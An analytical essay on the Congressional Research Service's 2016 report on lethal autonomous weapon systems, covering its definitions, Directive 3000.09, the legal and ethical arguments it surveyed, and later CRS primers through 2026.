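# The Congressional Research Service report "Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems: Issues for Congress" (2016) and its successors

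## Where the 2016 report came from and how it defines an autonomous weapon

A lethal autonomous weapon system (LAWS) is a weapon that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by a human operator. Weapons that come close to this description have existed for decades, mainly guns and missiles that defend ships and bases against incoming fire faster than a person could. Since the early 2010s, governments, soldiers, lawyers and campaigners have argued over whether states should build weapons with more autonomy, and under what rules. The Congressional Research Service's *Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2016) is a 27-page guide to that argument for members of the US Congress. It was published on April 14, 2016, as report R44466.

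The Congressional Research Service (CRS) is a nonpartisan agency within the Library of Congress that advises members of Congress. Its analysts describe proposals without making recommendations, which is why the report often attributes claims to "proponents" or "opponents" of a ban, whom it names only in the footnotes.

Three developments had brought the subject to Congress's attention by the spring of 2016. The Pentagon had made robotics and autonomy part of its "third offset" strategy, a plan to keep a military lead through technology that rivals could not easily copy, as it had with nuclear weapons in the 1950s and precision weapons from the 1970s. Human Rights Watch and other groups were campaigning for an international ban on fully autonomous weapons. The parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty that restricts or bans particular weapons, had held expert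 meetings on lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS) in Geneva in 2014 and 2015.

The 2016 report's first footnote names Thomas B. Payne, a US Air Force Fellow at the Congressional Research Service (CRS), as its writer and says a legislative attorney contributed to the legal part. But readers will probably find the report listed under Nathan J. Lucas, the section research manager, as it is in a primer from CRS (2019). The most likely explanation is that after a fellow leaves, CRS lists the report under whoever looks after it. The attribution of *Artificial Intelligence and National Security* (2018) also changed. Its title page names Hoadley, a fellow, and Lucas, but the 2019 primer, published less than a year later, credits it to a third analyst, Kelley M. Sayler. The ideas discussed below are Payne's, or Payne's synthesis of other people's.

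### Directive 3000.09 as it stood in 2012

When Payne wrote, the only American rules on these weapons were the Pentagon's. Ashton Carter, then deputy secretary of defense, had signed the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, on November 21, 2012. Two days earlier, Human Rights Watch and a Harvard Law School clinic had released *Losing Humanity*, their case against "killer robots". No other country had yet announced a policy on fully autonomous weapons, according to Human Rights Watch's *Review of the 2012 US Policy on Autonomy in Weapons Systems* (2013).

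The directive classifies weapons by whether a human or the weapon itself selects the target. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only individual targets or specific target groups that a human operator has selected. This class includes "fire and forget" missiles, even though they home in on the target unaided. An autonomous weapon selects and engages targets itself. A human-supervised autonomous weapon is a type of autonomous weapon that an operator can watch and halt before the damage becomes unacceptable.

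Most writers describe these classes in terms that the directive does not use. Scharre and Horowitz (2015), in *An Introduction to Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, a think-tank paper on which Payne drew heavily, describe a human "in the loop" as one who decides which specific targets the weapon will engage. A human "on the loop" does not choose the targets but can monitor the weapon and stop it. When the human is "out of the loop", nobody can monitor or stop the weapon. Horowitz (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, complained that even Pentagon officials often cite a nonexistent rule requiring a human in the loop.

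The directive requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force." The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) explains that humans must decide how, when, where and why a weapon is used, but need not control each attack manually. The US government told other states in 2018 that "appropriate" was a flexible term, because the right level differs between weapons and even between functions of one weapon. Such a flexible standard gives reviewers little to measure a design against, so the directive's practical force lay in its procedures.

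Under those procedures, a weapon with autonomous functions needed approval before formal development and again before fielding, unless its intended use fell on a short list of exceptions. The approval had to come from the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for acquisition, technology and logistics, and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Before development, they checked, among other things, that the weapon would finish an attack within the time its commander intended, or else break off or ask for instructions. They also checked that engineers had planned realistic tests and that lawyers had completed a preliminary review. Before fielding, they looked for test results, adequate training and a full legal review. If the military need was urgent, the deputy secretary could waive everything except the legal review.

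The exceptions went through the ordinary process for buying weapons. One covered semi-autonomous weapons, provided that any aboard an unmanned platform would not select new targets after losing contact with the operator. Another covered non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment, such as some electronic attack. The most relevant exception here allowed human-supervised autonomous weapons to be used for local defense of manned bases, ships and vehicles against attacks that came too fast or in too great a number, so long as the weapons did not select humans as targets. The directive did not cover mines, unguided munitions or cyber operations.

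Payne calls this directive the de facto national policy because no statute governed the research, development or deployment of LAWS. But it bound only the Pentagon's own components, and the Pentagon could rewrite it without a vote in Congress, as it did in January 2023. The 2012 text was also set to expire on November 21, 2022, unless officials renewed it.

### Did a human choose the target?

Much of the literature that Payne surveyed defines lethal autonomy as the directive does, by whether a human makes the targeting decision, but the seven definitions in an appendix vary. The directive and Christof Heyns, then the UN special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, use almost the same words. The International Committee of the Red Cross bases its definition on the "critical functions" of acquiring, tracking, selecting and attacking targets. Human Rights Watch and the Harvard clinic describe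 weapons that fire "without meaningful human intervention", so their definition depends on what counts as "meaningful". The ethicists Wendell Wallach and Colin Allen count any unsupervised activity by a robot, a definition broad enough to include a robotic vacuum cleaner. Ian Anthony and Chris Holland of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute consider the machine's capacity for discretionary decisions, and whether and when a human supervises it. Scharre and Horowitz decline to give autonomy a single meaning. They think people use the word for three separate things: the relationship between human and machine, the complexity of the machine, and the kind of decision it takes over.

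Payne first objects that the human-targeting test is too broad, because it would classify weapons as autonomous that nobody regards that way. For example, a crew might fire a cruise missile at a building that intelligence reports have identified as a terrorist base. People come and go before the missile lands, so no human chose the particular people who happen to be inside. Unguided bombs kill unknown people in the same way.

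He also finds the test too narrow. If a missile or a robot with a gun carries out an order to kill everyone at a given location, the human choice of target is the same, yet only the robot strikes most people as acting autonomously. In another example, an air-to-air missile flies toward a group of hostile aircraft, and its software examines nearby airliners and rejects them as targets. A robot soldier enters a village with orders to kill enemy fighters and spare civilians. Payne asks whether the two cases differ in anything except how far we trust the machine to tell friend from foe.

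The first half of Payne's argument is weaker than it looks because it reads "target" as "person", and few definitions require a human to select each individual who dies. The directive refers to an individual target or a specific group of targets. A base is a target in that sense, and the planner who sends the cruise missile has chosen it. The directive also explicitly excludes unguided bombs, so neither of his counterexamples applies to the Pentagon's version of the test.

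Payne mentions a robot programmed to hunt down one individual across a region. Because a human selected the target, the robot counts as semi-autonomous under the directive and is exempt from the senior review. Yet it would decide for itself where to search, whom to identify as the target, and when to shoot. Those are the decisions that worry people about autonomous weapons, and a definition based only on target selection leaves them out.

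### Two measures in place of one

Payne's replacement is a continuum with two measures. Target specificity is how narrowly a human specifies the target, by place, time and description, when setting the weapon in motion. Execution flexibility is the range of actions the weapon can then start on its own to pursue its goal. A robotic tank guarding a perimeter has far more execution flexibility than a landmine guarding the same ground, because the tank can take many actions and the landmine only one.

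A weapon becomes more autonomous as its target specificity falls and its execution flexibility grows. Payne's wording is confusing here, since he writes that "broad targeting specificity" makes a weapon seem autonomous. By "broad" he must mean loose, because a few pages later he says ship defenses, which he treats as hardly controversial, have *high* target specificity. He suggests that both measures matter because vague orders and wide freedom of action make people uneasy about where the decision was made and whether anyone could have predicted it.

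Six systems from the report illustrate the scheme. Payne rates the first three himself, and the other ratings follow from his definitions. The last column applies the 2012 directive as if each weapon were American.

| Weapon | Target specificity | Execution flexibility | Treatment under the 2012 directive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phalanx ship defense | High: incoming threats to this ship, now | Low: it shoots at what meets strict criteria | Human-supervised autonomous; ordinary approval |
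| Cruise missile | High: a structure chosen before launch | Some: it guides itself to the aim point | Semi-autonomous; ordinary approval |
| Encapsulated torpedo | Middling: hostile ships in a guarded area, at any time | Some: the torpedo pursues the ship | Autonomous, with senior review; outside the directive if it counts as a mine |
| Israeli Harpy drone | Fairly low: any hostile radar in a wide area | Some: it searches, then dives | Autonomous; senior review |
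| South Korean border gun | High if a human consents to each shot, lower if not | Low: a fixed tower | Semi-autonomous with consent; autonomous, with senior review, without it |
| Imagined robot soldier | Low: enemy fighters somewhere in a village | High: it moves, searches and attacks as it sees fit | Autonomous; senior review |

The two approaches differ most clearly on Phalanx, which the US Navy has used against missiles since the 1970s. Phalanx fires without a human decision when a threat arrives too quickly for one, so the directive's definition puts it in the same class as the Harpy, a drone that loiters over enemy territory until it detects a radar and then destroys it. On Payne's measures, Phalanx belongs with the cruise missile, because its crew has tightly fixed the place, time and kind of object it can attack. He notes that even Human Rights Watch prefers to call such defenses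 "automated". In practice, the Pentagon reached much the same result through the local-defense exception. Its conditions (manned sites, urgent attacks, no human targets) limit the place, time and description of targets, so they amount to a target-specificity test.

The encapsulated torpedo is a stationary weapon that waits in a guarded area and fires a torpedo at a hostile ship that enters. Payne lowers its rating for target specificity because time passes between the human decision and the attack, and because telling hostile ships from civilian ones takes finer judgment if both use the water. The directive does not apply to mines, and Payne describes the weapon as a kind of mine, but the directive's glossary does not define the term. If the weapon does not count as a mine, three senior officials must review it.

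Payne writes that South Korea's gun towers on the border with the North can fire on their own, but that their current orders require human consent. Scharre and Horowitz found conflicting accounts of whether the guns have this capacity. If they do, changing the orders would move a tower from one class to another without any change to its hardware. A tower that fired without consent would also lose any claim to the local-defense exception, because its targets are people.

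Payne concludes from cases like this that a weapon covers a range on the continuum, and has a definite degree of autonomy only once someone activates it with particular instructions. People who call a weapon "autonomous" usually mean that it could act autonomously at its least restrictive setting. He warns that this habit leads lawmakers to regulate each platform separately, when they would do better to define permissible and impermissible conditions of use for all devices. A footnote compares this to regulating bombs by their "expected collateral casualties", even though the same bomb can be a lawful weapon or the instrument of a war crime depending on where someone drops it.

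The advice is sound, though it differs less from existing policy than Payne suggests. The directive's rules already depended on how the military intended to use a weapon, and combatant commanders could not employ or modify one outside its approved uses without new permission. A harder problem is that conditions of use are easy to change and hard to see. An inspector can count gun towers but can't easily tell whether the operator must press a button before each shot, because that depends on software and orders, which a government can change overnight.

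Payne's measures also omit whether a human can stop the weapon once it has started. Two Harpy-like drones with identical instructions, one with a working abort link and one without, would sit at the same point on his continuum but fall into different classes under the directive. He also gives no units, no thresholds and no way to weigh one measure against the other. His scheme therefore can't determine whether the robot hunting a single man, with its precise target and great freedom of action, is more autonomous than the Harpy, with its loosely defined target and narrow range of actions.

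### The scheme against a 2026 critique

In July 2026, after the White House had ordered an update of the directive, Noah Tan addressed the same problem from the Pentagon's perspective in Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*. Tan wants to tighten the existing classes and does not discuss Payne, so his examples are a fair test of the older scheme.

Some of Tan's examples resemble those in the 2016 report. The American company Anduril makes the Altius 600 and 700 drones, which according to Tan can carry out a whole mission alone. Anduril has marketed them with an operator on the loop, but in 2023 its chief executive described the operator making the final decision on each attack, which puts the human in the loop. The same drone can therefore have a human in, on or out of the loop, much like the Korean gun. Tan concludes, as Payne does, that a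 weapon's autonomy depends partly on the choice to let it act.

The Libyan case supports Payne's definition less well. A 2021 UN report described attacks there on convoys and retreating fighters by Turkish Kargu-2 drones with no data link to an operator. Some analysts have called this full autonomy, which the manufacturer disputes. Under Payne's measures, the answer depends on what instructions the drones carried at launch, and only the people who launched them know that. The definition is therefore of limited help to outsiders trying to establish what happened on a battlefield.

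Tan's sharpest criticism is of the phrase "specific target group", on which the line between semi-autonomous and autonomous weapons depends. The 2012 directive did not define it. The current text gives examples, such as a particular formation of enemy tanks, but does not specify how tightly bounded a group must be. Tan imagines a brigade that launches a drone swarm at a tank formation spotted 20 minutes earlier. The tanks have scattered for cover by the time the drones arrive, and Tan asks whether the swarm may now search the area for individual tanks that supposedly belonged to the formation.

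Payne's vocabulary describes this well. At launch, the target was specific in place, time and description. Twenty minutes later, the place and time are out of date, and the description has loosened from "that formation" to something like "tanks near here". Execution flexibility has also risen, since the drones must now search. Autonomy has increased in mid-flight without anyone deciding that it should, and a two-way classification cannot express that. But Payne treats the degree of autonomy as fixed at launch, which this case contradicts, and he cannot say when the swarm must give up. The directive handles the second problem better. Under the 2012 text, a weapon must break off or seek human input if it cannot finish within the time its commander intended, and the current version adds a limit on geographic area.

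Neither approach resolves Tan's last worry. Companies now sell what one of them, Scale AI, calls "agentic warfare", in which AI systems gather data, plan operations and propose courses of action to a commander. If software nominates a building and a tired officer approves it, the missile that follows is semi-autonomous under the directive and has high target specificity on Payne's scale. Both approaches classify the weapon, but much of the autonomy here is in the software used before the launch. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, a 2026 paper from a Washington think tank, would therefore treat the whole "kill chain", from finding a target to striking it, as a weapon system in its own right. Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn, both former Pentagon officials, disagree in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Autonomous Weapons Debate (Still) Has a Definition Problem* (October 2026). They argue that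 software that recommends targets is not a weapon system, and that humans still decide whether to pass the targets on. Their view keeps the categories distinct, but it doesn't show how much judgment the human contributed, which target specificity was supposed to capture.

Horowitz and Kahn end up close to Payne on the main point. They want people to ask how autonomous a weapon is rather than whether it is autonomous, and they think the answer depends on both the technology and human choices about its use. Payne took a lot from Horowitz's 2015 paper, so the agreement is not quite independent. CRS took a different approach. By April 2018 Hoadley and Lucas were defining LAWS in the directive's words, and the agency's March 2026 primer does the same, with no mention of target specificity or execution flexibility.

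## The arguments the report sets out on military value, risk, law and ethics

More than half of the Congressional Research Service report surveys what others had argued by early 2016. Payne sorts the arguments into three groups (benefits and risks, law, and ethics) and offers no data of his own. Little data existed, because few armies had used anything like the disputed weapons. Some claims look different once the reader sees in the footnotes who made them.

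### What armies stand to gain

Saving labor is the one undisputed benefit. Payne relied heavily on *Out of the Loop* (Schmitt and Thurnher, 2013), a law review article by two US Naval War College lawyers. It cites an estimate that a single Predator drone takes at least 55 people to operate. Payne's own example is software that flies a drone to and from the battlefield, so that a pilot takes the controls only for the strike. Because a human still does the killing, the example supports automation in general but has little bearing on LAWS.

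Speed is a better argument for autonomy. Payne explains it with the "OODA loop", the cycle of observing, orienting, deciding and acting that the US Air Force colonel John Boyd used to describe combat. If one force completes the cycle faster than its opponent, it can act again before the opponent responds to its first action. The opponent's response then fits a situation that has passed, and the opponent falls further behind with each round. Schmitt and Thurnher conclude that a force without fully autonomous weapons will inevitably cede the initiative. Noel Sharkey, a roboticist who opposes such weapons, also expects the pace of battle to push humans out of targeting.

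The argument about speed holds only where the human decision is the main source of delay. This is the case when a missile is seconds from a ship, but the 2012 directive already let crews leave that decision to a machine. A drone that has searched for a radar for three hours loses little by waiting half a minute for a human decision, provided it can receive one.

A remotely controlled weapon is useless if an enemy jams its radio link, whereas an autonomous weapon can carry on. Payne lists this as an advantage and later lists loss of control as a risk, but does not mention that the two are closely connected, since an operator would need the same link to call off an attack.

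The remaining benefit is moral. Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, argued that a machine would feel no fear or anger, and that soldiers might behave better with robots watching them. Payne's footnotes show that some critics of the weapons, including Christof Heyns and the ethicist Wendell Wallach, accepted that machines might do better than people in some respects. Schmitt and Thurnher give the example of the USS *Vincennes*, which shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. The ship's computers correctly showed that the aircraft was climbing, but the crew, under stress, believed it was diving to attack.

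Human Rights Watch had argued that emotion also restrains killing, and that a dictator could rely on robots when troops might refuse to fire on their own people. Schmitt and Thurnher answered by citing Rwanda and the Balkans, where emotion did very little to restrain killing. Neither side's examples settle much. The *Vincennes* case supports having crews who trust their instruments as much as it supports removing the crew.

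### Which risks come from autonomy itself?

Scharre (2016) makes the most careful argument about safety in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*. He assumes that the weapon works lawfully most of the time, and asks how much harm it could do between when it starts to fail and when someone corrects it. This harm, which he calls the weapon's damage potential, grows with its firepower, speed, range and ammunition, and with how long correction takes. A human who approves each shot may well approve a wrong one, but can then see the result and withhold the next approval. An autonomous weapon could keep firing until its magazine is empty.

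Unlike soldiers, autonomous weapons that run the same software can all make the same mistake at once, which multiplies the harm. Scharre's worst case is a large number of weapons turning on their own side. As an example of a shared flaw, he cites the F-22 fighter's first deployment to the Pacific, when eight aircraft lost all their onboard computers as they crossed the international date line. Testing had missed the problem. Scharre puts the error rate of rigorously tested code at 0.1 to 0.5 per 1,000 lines. At that rate, the F-35 fighter's more than 20 million lines would contain at least 2,000 errors. Most would presumably be harmless, but nobody knows beforehand which. Crewed aircraft can share flaws too, as the F-22s did, but an autonomous weapon has no person who could notice the flaw and stop firing.

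Escalation raises the same difficulty. If two hostile forces both have autonomous weapons and one weapon fires by mistake, the other side's weapons could respond at machine speed, and fighting could spread before either government understands what happened. Payne, citing Schmitt and Thurnher, replies that autonomous weapons are no more destructive than other weapons, and that armies are unlikely to let large numbers of them roam with freedom to fire. The first reply doesn't address the fear, which is about speed. The second fits poorly with the OODA argument that the side that waits for a human loses.

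The two sides are closer on hacking. Schmitt and Thurnher call enemy tampering "the one real risk", and Payne adds that nearly all modern weapons depend on computers anyway. A weapon that needs no constant radio link also gives an enemy fewer signals to hijack. Autonomy may therefore lower the chance of a break-in, but each break-in does more damage if the enemy finds a flaw that a whole fleet shares.

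Sharkey and Heyns also feared an arms race in which rivals, and then terrorists, would acquire the weapons and use them less carefully. The law professors Kenneth Anderson and Matthew Waxman replied that rivals were already building them and that civilian technology would spread regardless. Others will try to copy any decisive weapon, but software is easier to copy than a stealth bomber.

The objections about the politics of war are the weakest as arguments about autonomy. Critics said that leaders would fight more readily if their own soldiers were safe, and that enemies with no soldiers to kill would attack civilians. Anderson and Waxman replied that any weapon that protects soldiers has the first effect. They also likened keeping soldiers in danger to restrain politicians to taking hostages. Payne's replies about attacks on civilians all come from one interview with Shawn Steene, whose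 Pentagon office was responsible for Directive 3000.09. Steene was not a neutral source, but the reasoning holds, because remotely piloted drones already kept American crews out of danger in 2016 without autonomous targeting.

### "Top down" and "bottom up" AI

How often a weapon fails depends on its software, and the 2016 report's account of AI software is now badly dated. A text box drawn from the physicist Michio Kaku's popular book *Physics of the Future* (2011) describes two ways to build AI. In the "top down" approach, programmers write the rules in advance. In the "bottom up" approach, they use neural networks, which learn by trial and error as a baby does. Payne suggests that designers could give top-down weapons strict legal limits or a "kill switch". He associates bottom-up weapons with swarms of small, simple machines and thinks a human override might be harder to include in them.

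This mixes up separate things, since a swarm can run on hand-written rules and a neural network can be enormous. Engineers can build limits on area and time around either kind of software. They can also add a kill switch to either, which requires a working link and a mechanism that stops the weapon. But once a network has learned to recognize fighters, they can't simply add a rule against shooting civilians, because applying the rule would depend on how the network sorts people into fighters and civilians.

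Scharre, writing two months before Payne, described the difficulty better. He cited a 2015 experiment by Anh Nguyen, Jason Yosinski and Jeff Clune on neural networks that classify images. The networks identified animals and other objects, with more than 99.6 percent confidence, in pictures that look to people like static or wavy lines. Scharre was troubled that no human would have made these errors, which leaves an operator unable to guess where the next one will occur. The errors alone did not trouble him, since the networks generally performed well. He added that complicated hand-written software can be opaque too.

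The leading AI systems of 2026 are neural networks that learned from data, so the report's harder case is now the normal one. Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026), in *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules*, calls many AI-enabled weapons "black boxes". Payne records the reply that demanding certainty from machines holds them to a standard no soldier meets. That is fair regarding the number of errors, but commanders have long experience of how soldiers go wrong and can plan for it.

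### Would the weapons be lawful?

Schmitt and Thurnher accuse Human Rights Watch of confusing weapons that are unlawful in themselves with lawful weapons used unlawfully. Schmitt (2013) had already illustrated the difference in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* with biological weapons, which are unlawful even against enemy soldiers, and a rifle, which is lawful even though someone could use it unlawfully to shoot a civilian.

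A weapons review covers only whether the weapon is unlawful in itself. Article 36 of the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires states to check whether the use of a new weapon would break international law. The United States has not joined the protocol but reviews its weapons anyway. Its lawyers ask whether a specific rule bans the weapon, whether it causes suffering that serves no military purpose (Payne's example is glass ammunition), and whether it can be aimed at a military target. They judge the intended use rather than every possible misuse.

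An autonomous weapon that can't tell a civilian from a soldier could pass such a review. Schmitt and Thurnher imagine using one against tanks in a remote desert where there are no civilians. They compare it to Iraq's inaccurate Scud missiles in the 1990–91 Gulf War, which were lawful against troops in open desert but unlawful against cities. Human Rights Watch's *Making the Case* (2016), an update of a paper Payne had cited, responds that defenders of cluster munitions also described lone targets in empty deserts, but armies then used the munitions in populated areas of Iraq in 2003 and Lebanon in 2006.

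Both arguments can be right. The desert case refutes the claim that every autonomous weapon is illegal by nature. The history of cluster munitions is evidence of how armies use a weapon once they own it, which is a reason to write new law. Schmitt and Thurnher also concede more than Payne reports. They say a weapon meant for use against people in cities would be unlawful in itself unless it could distinguish fighters from civilians. Even the desert weapon would need a geographic limit, and arguably a time limit.

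Distinction, the duty to tell military targets from civilians and attack only military targets, is especially important in towns. Payne takes a case from Marcello Guarini and Paul Bello, who wrote on robots and the ethics of war. A robot is searching houses for fighters when someone runs toward it, screaming, with something metallic in his hand. He may be attacking, or he may be a terrified resident holding a pan. Human Rights Watch thinks that telling the two apart requires reading intention from voice, face and posture, which humans can do because they identify with other humans. Arkin argues that the robot can hold its fire until the man attacks because it has no life of its own to protect, and Schmitt and Thurnher adopt this argument.

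Waiting solves this case, but the benefit doesn't come from autonomy, because a remotely controlled machine can wait too. The benefit also shrinks when soldiers are searching the house beside the robot, because their lives are then at stake. For harder cases, Schmitt and Thurnher propose scoring doubt. A small body, possibly a child's, would count against firing, and a carried weapon would count in favor. They admit that building this would be "highly challenging".

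Payne passes over a rule that may matter more, the duty of precaution. It requires an attacker to choose the available weapon likely to harm the fewest civilians, provided that it achieves the same military result. Payne writes that this duty has generated little meaningful debate, but Schmitt and Thurnher call it "the key to the controversy". On their reading, it forbids an autonomous weapon if a human-controlled one would achieve the same result with less civilian harm and no significant added risk to its operator. It also means that a ban could lead to more civilian deaths wherever the autonomous weapon would do less harm. Much of the dispute therefore depends on which weapon harms fewer civilians, which the 2016 report does not measure.

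Proportionality is harder still for a machine. The rule forbids attacks whose expected civilian harm is excessive for the military advantage expected. Software can help estimate the harm, for example from a bomb's blast and the construction of nearby buildings, and the American military already makes such estimates. But the advantage depends on the state of the war. Schmitt and Thurnher note that destroying a command post is worth more early on than when the enemy is nearly beaten. They would therefore have a commander set in advance an acceptable level of civilian harm for each kind of target, say one civilian per tank in intense fighting, and have the weapon break off the attack if its sensors predict more.

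Human Rights Watch objects that the lawfulness of an attack depends on conditions when the weapon strikes, which nobody can fully foresee at launch. It quotes Heyns's view that the assessment required "distinctively human judgement". Payne reports that the other side responds by proposing a time limit on the mission.

A commander's judgment becomes outdated, as Schmitt and Thurnher accept, because fronts move and civilians change their routines. The time limit deals well with this problem by stopping the weapon from acting on an old estimate. It doesn't help when something changes before the limit expires, such as a tank crew surrendering two minutes after launch. Someone must also decide how long the limit should be, and the answer for a city street will differ from the answer for the open sea. The limit also doesn't improve the sensors, so if they miss a family in a cellar, the weapon will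 kill the family while staying within its threshold.

Payne points out that a cruise missile may already fly for hours with no way to recall it. But its crew chose a particular building and could study who lives around it, whereas the commander of an autonomous weapon may not know where the attack will take place.

### Who answers for the dead

Human Rights Watch argues that if the weapon killed the family in the cellar, courts could probably convict nobody. A crime requires both an act and a guilty mind, and the machine has no mind. The commander did not order this attack, and the programmer did not foresee it. The doctrine of command responsibility punishes superiors who knew or should have known of a subordinate's crime and failed to prevent or punish it. It fits this case badly because an accident is not a crime and nobody can punish a robot. A lawsuit would also face obstacles, because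 American law largely shields the government and its weapons contractors from such claims.

Schmitt and Thurnher reply that a human always programs the weapon and decides to launch it. A commander who sends a weapon that can't distinguish civilians from combatants into a crowded area commits the war crime of indiscriminate attack, and superiors who knew and did nothing share the guilt. Anderson and Waxman thought the debate focused too much on individual guilt and that the state using the weapon should answer for it.

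These replies don't address the case that worries Human Rights Watch. The group accepts that courts could hold a commander responsible for deploying the weapon to commit a crime. The gap in responsibility is clearest when a careful commander's weapon does something nobody expected. Criminal law already generally spares such commanders when an ordinary missile malfunctions, so the gap isn't new. Autonomy could still widen it, because an act that would have been a crime if a soldier had done it could count as a malfunction. State responsibility might bring the survivors compensation, but only if the state admits fault or someone can compel it to pay.

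Castellanos-Jankiewicz argues that international law governs human decisions and so fails to capture killings like those in two attacks in Ukraine. In the first, about two years ago, a swarm of ten drones killed at least two soldiers near Bakhmut. In the second, in July 2026, a strike killed three civilians in Zaporizhzhia. The Bakhmut attack is weak support for his argument. The drones' Ukrainian maker, Alexander Kokhanovskyy, said of the area chosen for attack, "We just launch it and we know everything will be dead." Launching a weapon with that knowledge is a human decision that existing law can judge. Zaporizhzhia is the harder case, because a prosecutor would have to prove what the people who launched the weapon expected it to do.

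### The decision to kill

Some critics would object even to a weapon that made no mistakes. Christof Heyns, whom the report mistakenly calls "Christopher", found it morally problematic in itself for a machine to decide to take a human life. On this view, international human rights law rests on human dignity, and a machine that decides on its own to kill someone negates that dignity.

Opponents of a ban answered that this treats the machine as a person. They said that a missile with software that learns makes no more of a moral decision than any other missile, and that the decision to kill belongs to the commander who assigns the mission, sets its limits and launches the weapon. In a text box, Payne suggests instead that perhaps no single person or machine makes a "decision to kill" even now, since analysts select targets, computers estimate the damage, leaders write the rules of engagement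 and a sailor launches the cruise missile.

The two replies contradict each other. The case for holding the commander accountable depends on the commander making the decision, but according to the text box, responsibility in war is already so diffuse that nobody decides.

The complaint about treating machines as persons also does not answer a stronger version of the dignity argument. Even if the machine decides nothing, it may be that no one considered the man who died, only a category that included him. But this objection also applies to much of ordinary warfare. A gunner who shells a trench knows nothing about the men in it, so anyone who objects to the robot on these grounds has to object to the gunner too or explain the difference.

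*Machines should not make life and death decisions*, published on the International Committee of the Red Cross's law blog on December 3, 2026, calls for a ban on autonomous weapons that target people. Such a ban would not cover ship defenses or radar-hunting drones. It fits the dignity argument more closely than a ban on all autonomous weapons would, although attacks on radars and tanks can also kill their crews.

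If machines do turn out to make fewer mistakes than soldiers, Arkin's side can also reply that a villager whom a frightened soldier would have shot benefits more from a machine that doesn't fire than from knowing that a human made the choice.

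## What the report put before Congress, and what followed in Washington

None of these arguments had led to a U.S. law by April 2016. Payne set out Congress's options in three pages near the front of the Congressional Research Service report.

### The options in 2016

The best-known option was a complete ban on fully autonomous weapons, including research on them. Supporters said that bans on biological and chemical weapons had limited their use by major states and slowed their development. Opponents feared that a ban would stop research that might produce weapons better able to comply with the law of armed conflict. They also expected it to fail, because rival states and civilian companies would continue the work anyway and nobody could enforce a rule based on a term as vague as "fully autonomous". Supporters answered that skeptics had raised similar objections to bans on blinding lasers,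 antipersonnel landmines and cluster munitions.

Those precedents are less helpful in Washington than elsewhere because the United States has joined neither the landmine treaty nor the cluster munitions treaty. The two treaties show that other states can agree on a ban, but not that the Senate would approve one. The United States did accept the ban on blinding lasers, but states agreed to that ban in 1995, before such lasers were in wide use.

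Regulation had broader support, since people on both sides of the ban debate wanted some rules if there was no ban. States could write these rules into a CCW protocol, which might require them to disclose how they test weapons for legal compliance but let them keep the source code secret. Congress could also act alone by passing standards to supplement or replace Directive 3000.09.

Payne thought the lawyers who review new weapons might need technical help with autonomous ones, or a simulator in which to try them out. A lawyer can judge a bomb largely from known effects such as its blast radius, but whether an autonomous weapon is lawful depends on how it behaves in situations the lawyer may never see. Payne warned that if the manufacturer owned the software, the lawyers might receive only a reliability figure from the company's own tests. A lawyer cannot tell from a figure of 99 percent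 whether the other 1 percent of shots land in the sea or on a school. Each armed service had its own review procedure, and Payne suggested making the reviews more uniform or centralized, or giving them more money.

Congress could also require reports while a weapon was still going through acquisition and legal review, which it does not always do for other weapons. Payne gave the last two options one sentence each. Congress could control exports of technology with both civilian and military uses, and it would steer development through its budgets even if it passed no rules. One objection that Payne reports to a ban also applies to export controls, because much of the technology is civilian and spreads anyway.

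### Seven years of the primer

Since March 2019, CRS has covered American policy on LAWS mainly in a two-page primer by Kelley Sayler (IF11150). Its fifteenth version, dated March 26, 2026, was still current in June 2026. Much of the wording has stayed the same for years, so the changes are easy to find.

| Version | Does the United States have or develop LAWS? | Has any weapon gone through senior review? | Lists the 2016 report? |
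|---|---|---|---|
| CRS, March 2019 | "Not currently developing" them; none in the inventory | No | Yes |
| CRS, September 2022 | The same | No | Yes |
| CRS, November 2022 | "Not currently known to be developing" them; none in the inventory | None known | No |
| CRS, May 2023 | None in the inventory | Not mentioned | No |
| CRS, January 2025 | "Not known to currently have" any in the inventory | Not mentioned | No |
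| CRS, March 2026 | Officials "have not publicly confirmed" either way | Not mentioned | No |

The flat denial therefore disappeared from the primer between September 12 and November 14, 2022. The change does not show that the Pentagon had started building such weapons that autumn, since an analyst without access to classified programs has good reason to write "known" in any case. But by 2026 Sayler could no longer offer Congress the assurance in the 2019 primer that the country had no LAWS and was not developing any.

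CRS dropped the 2016 report from the reading list in the same two months and gave no reason. It probably did so because of the report's age, since the report was more than six years old and described a directive that officials planned to replace by the end of the year. Officials had also been preparing a handbook to guide senior leaders through the review since at least December 2020, when CRS first mentioned it.

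The four questions that Sayler suggested to Congress in 2019 were whether adversaries were developing LAWS, how to balance research with ethics, what position to take in Geneva, and whether the review process and legal standards would be good enough "if the United States chooses to develop LAWS". In November 2022 Sayler added questions about defenses against other countries' autonomous systems, restrictions on the Pentagon, and whether the United States should "initiate or accelerate" its own development.

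By March 2026, "initiate or accelerate" had become "slow or accelerate", and the question about reviews no longer contained "if". Both changes presuppose that there is some development to slow or review, although Sayler writes on the same page that officials have not confirmed any. Sayler also gave an example of a possible restriction, on using LAWS without human involvement. The question about Geneva was gone, and with it the questions' only mention of a ban, which Payne had put first.

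### The 2023 directive and three laws on reporting

When the Pentagon reissued Directive 3000.09 in January 2023, it kept the two senior reviews but changed who conducts them. According to the Congressional Research Service, the under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve a covered weapon before formal development and again before fielding. The under secretary for research and engineering joins them for the first review, and the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment joins them for the second. Under the 2012 text, one under secretary filled both of those roles, and the chairman took part instead of the vice chairman. The deputy secretary can still waive the senior review in cases of "urgent military need".

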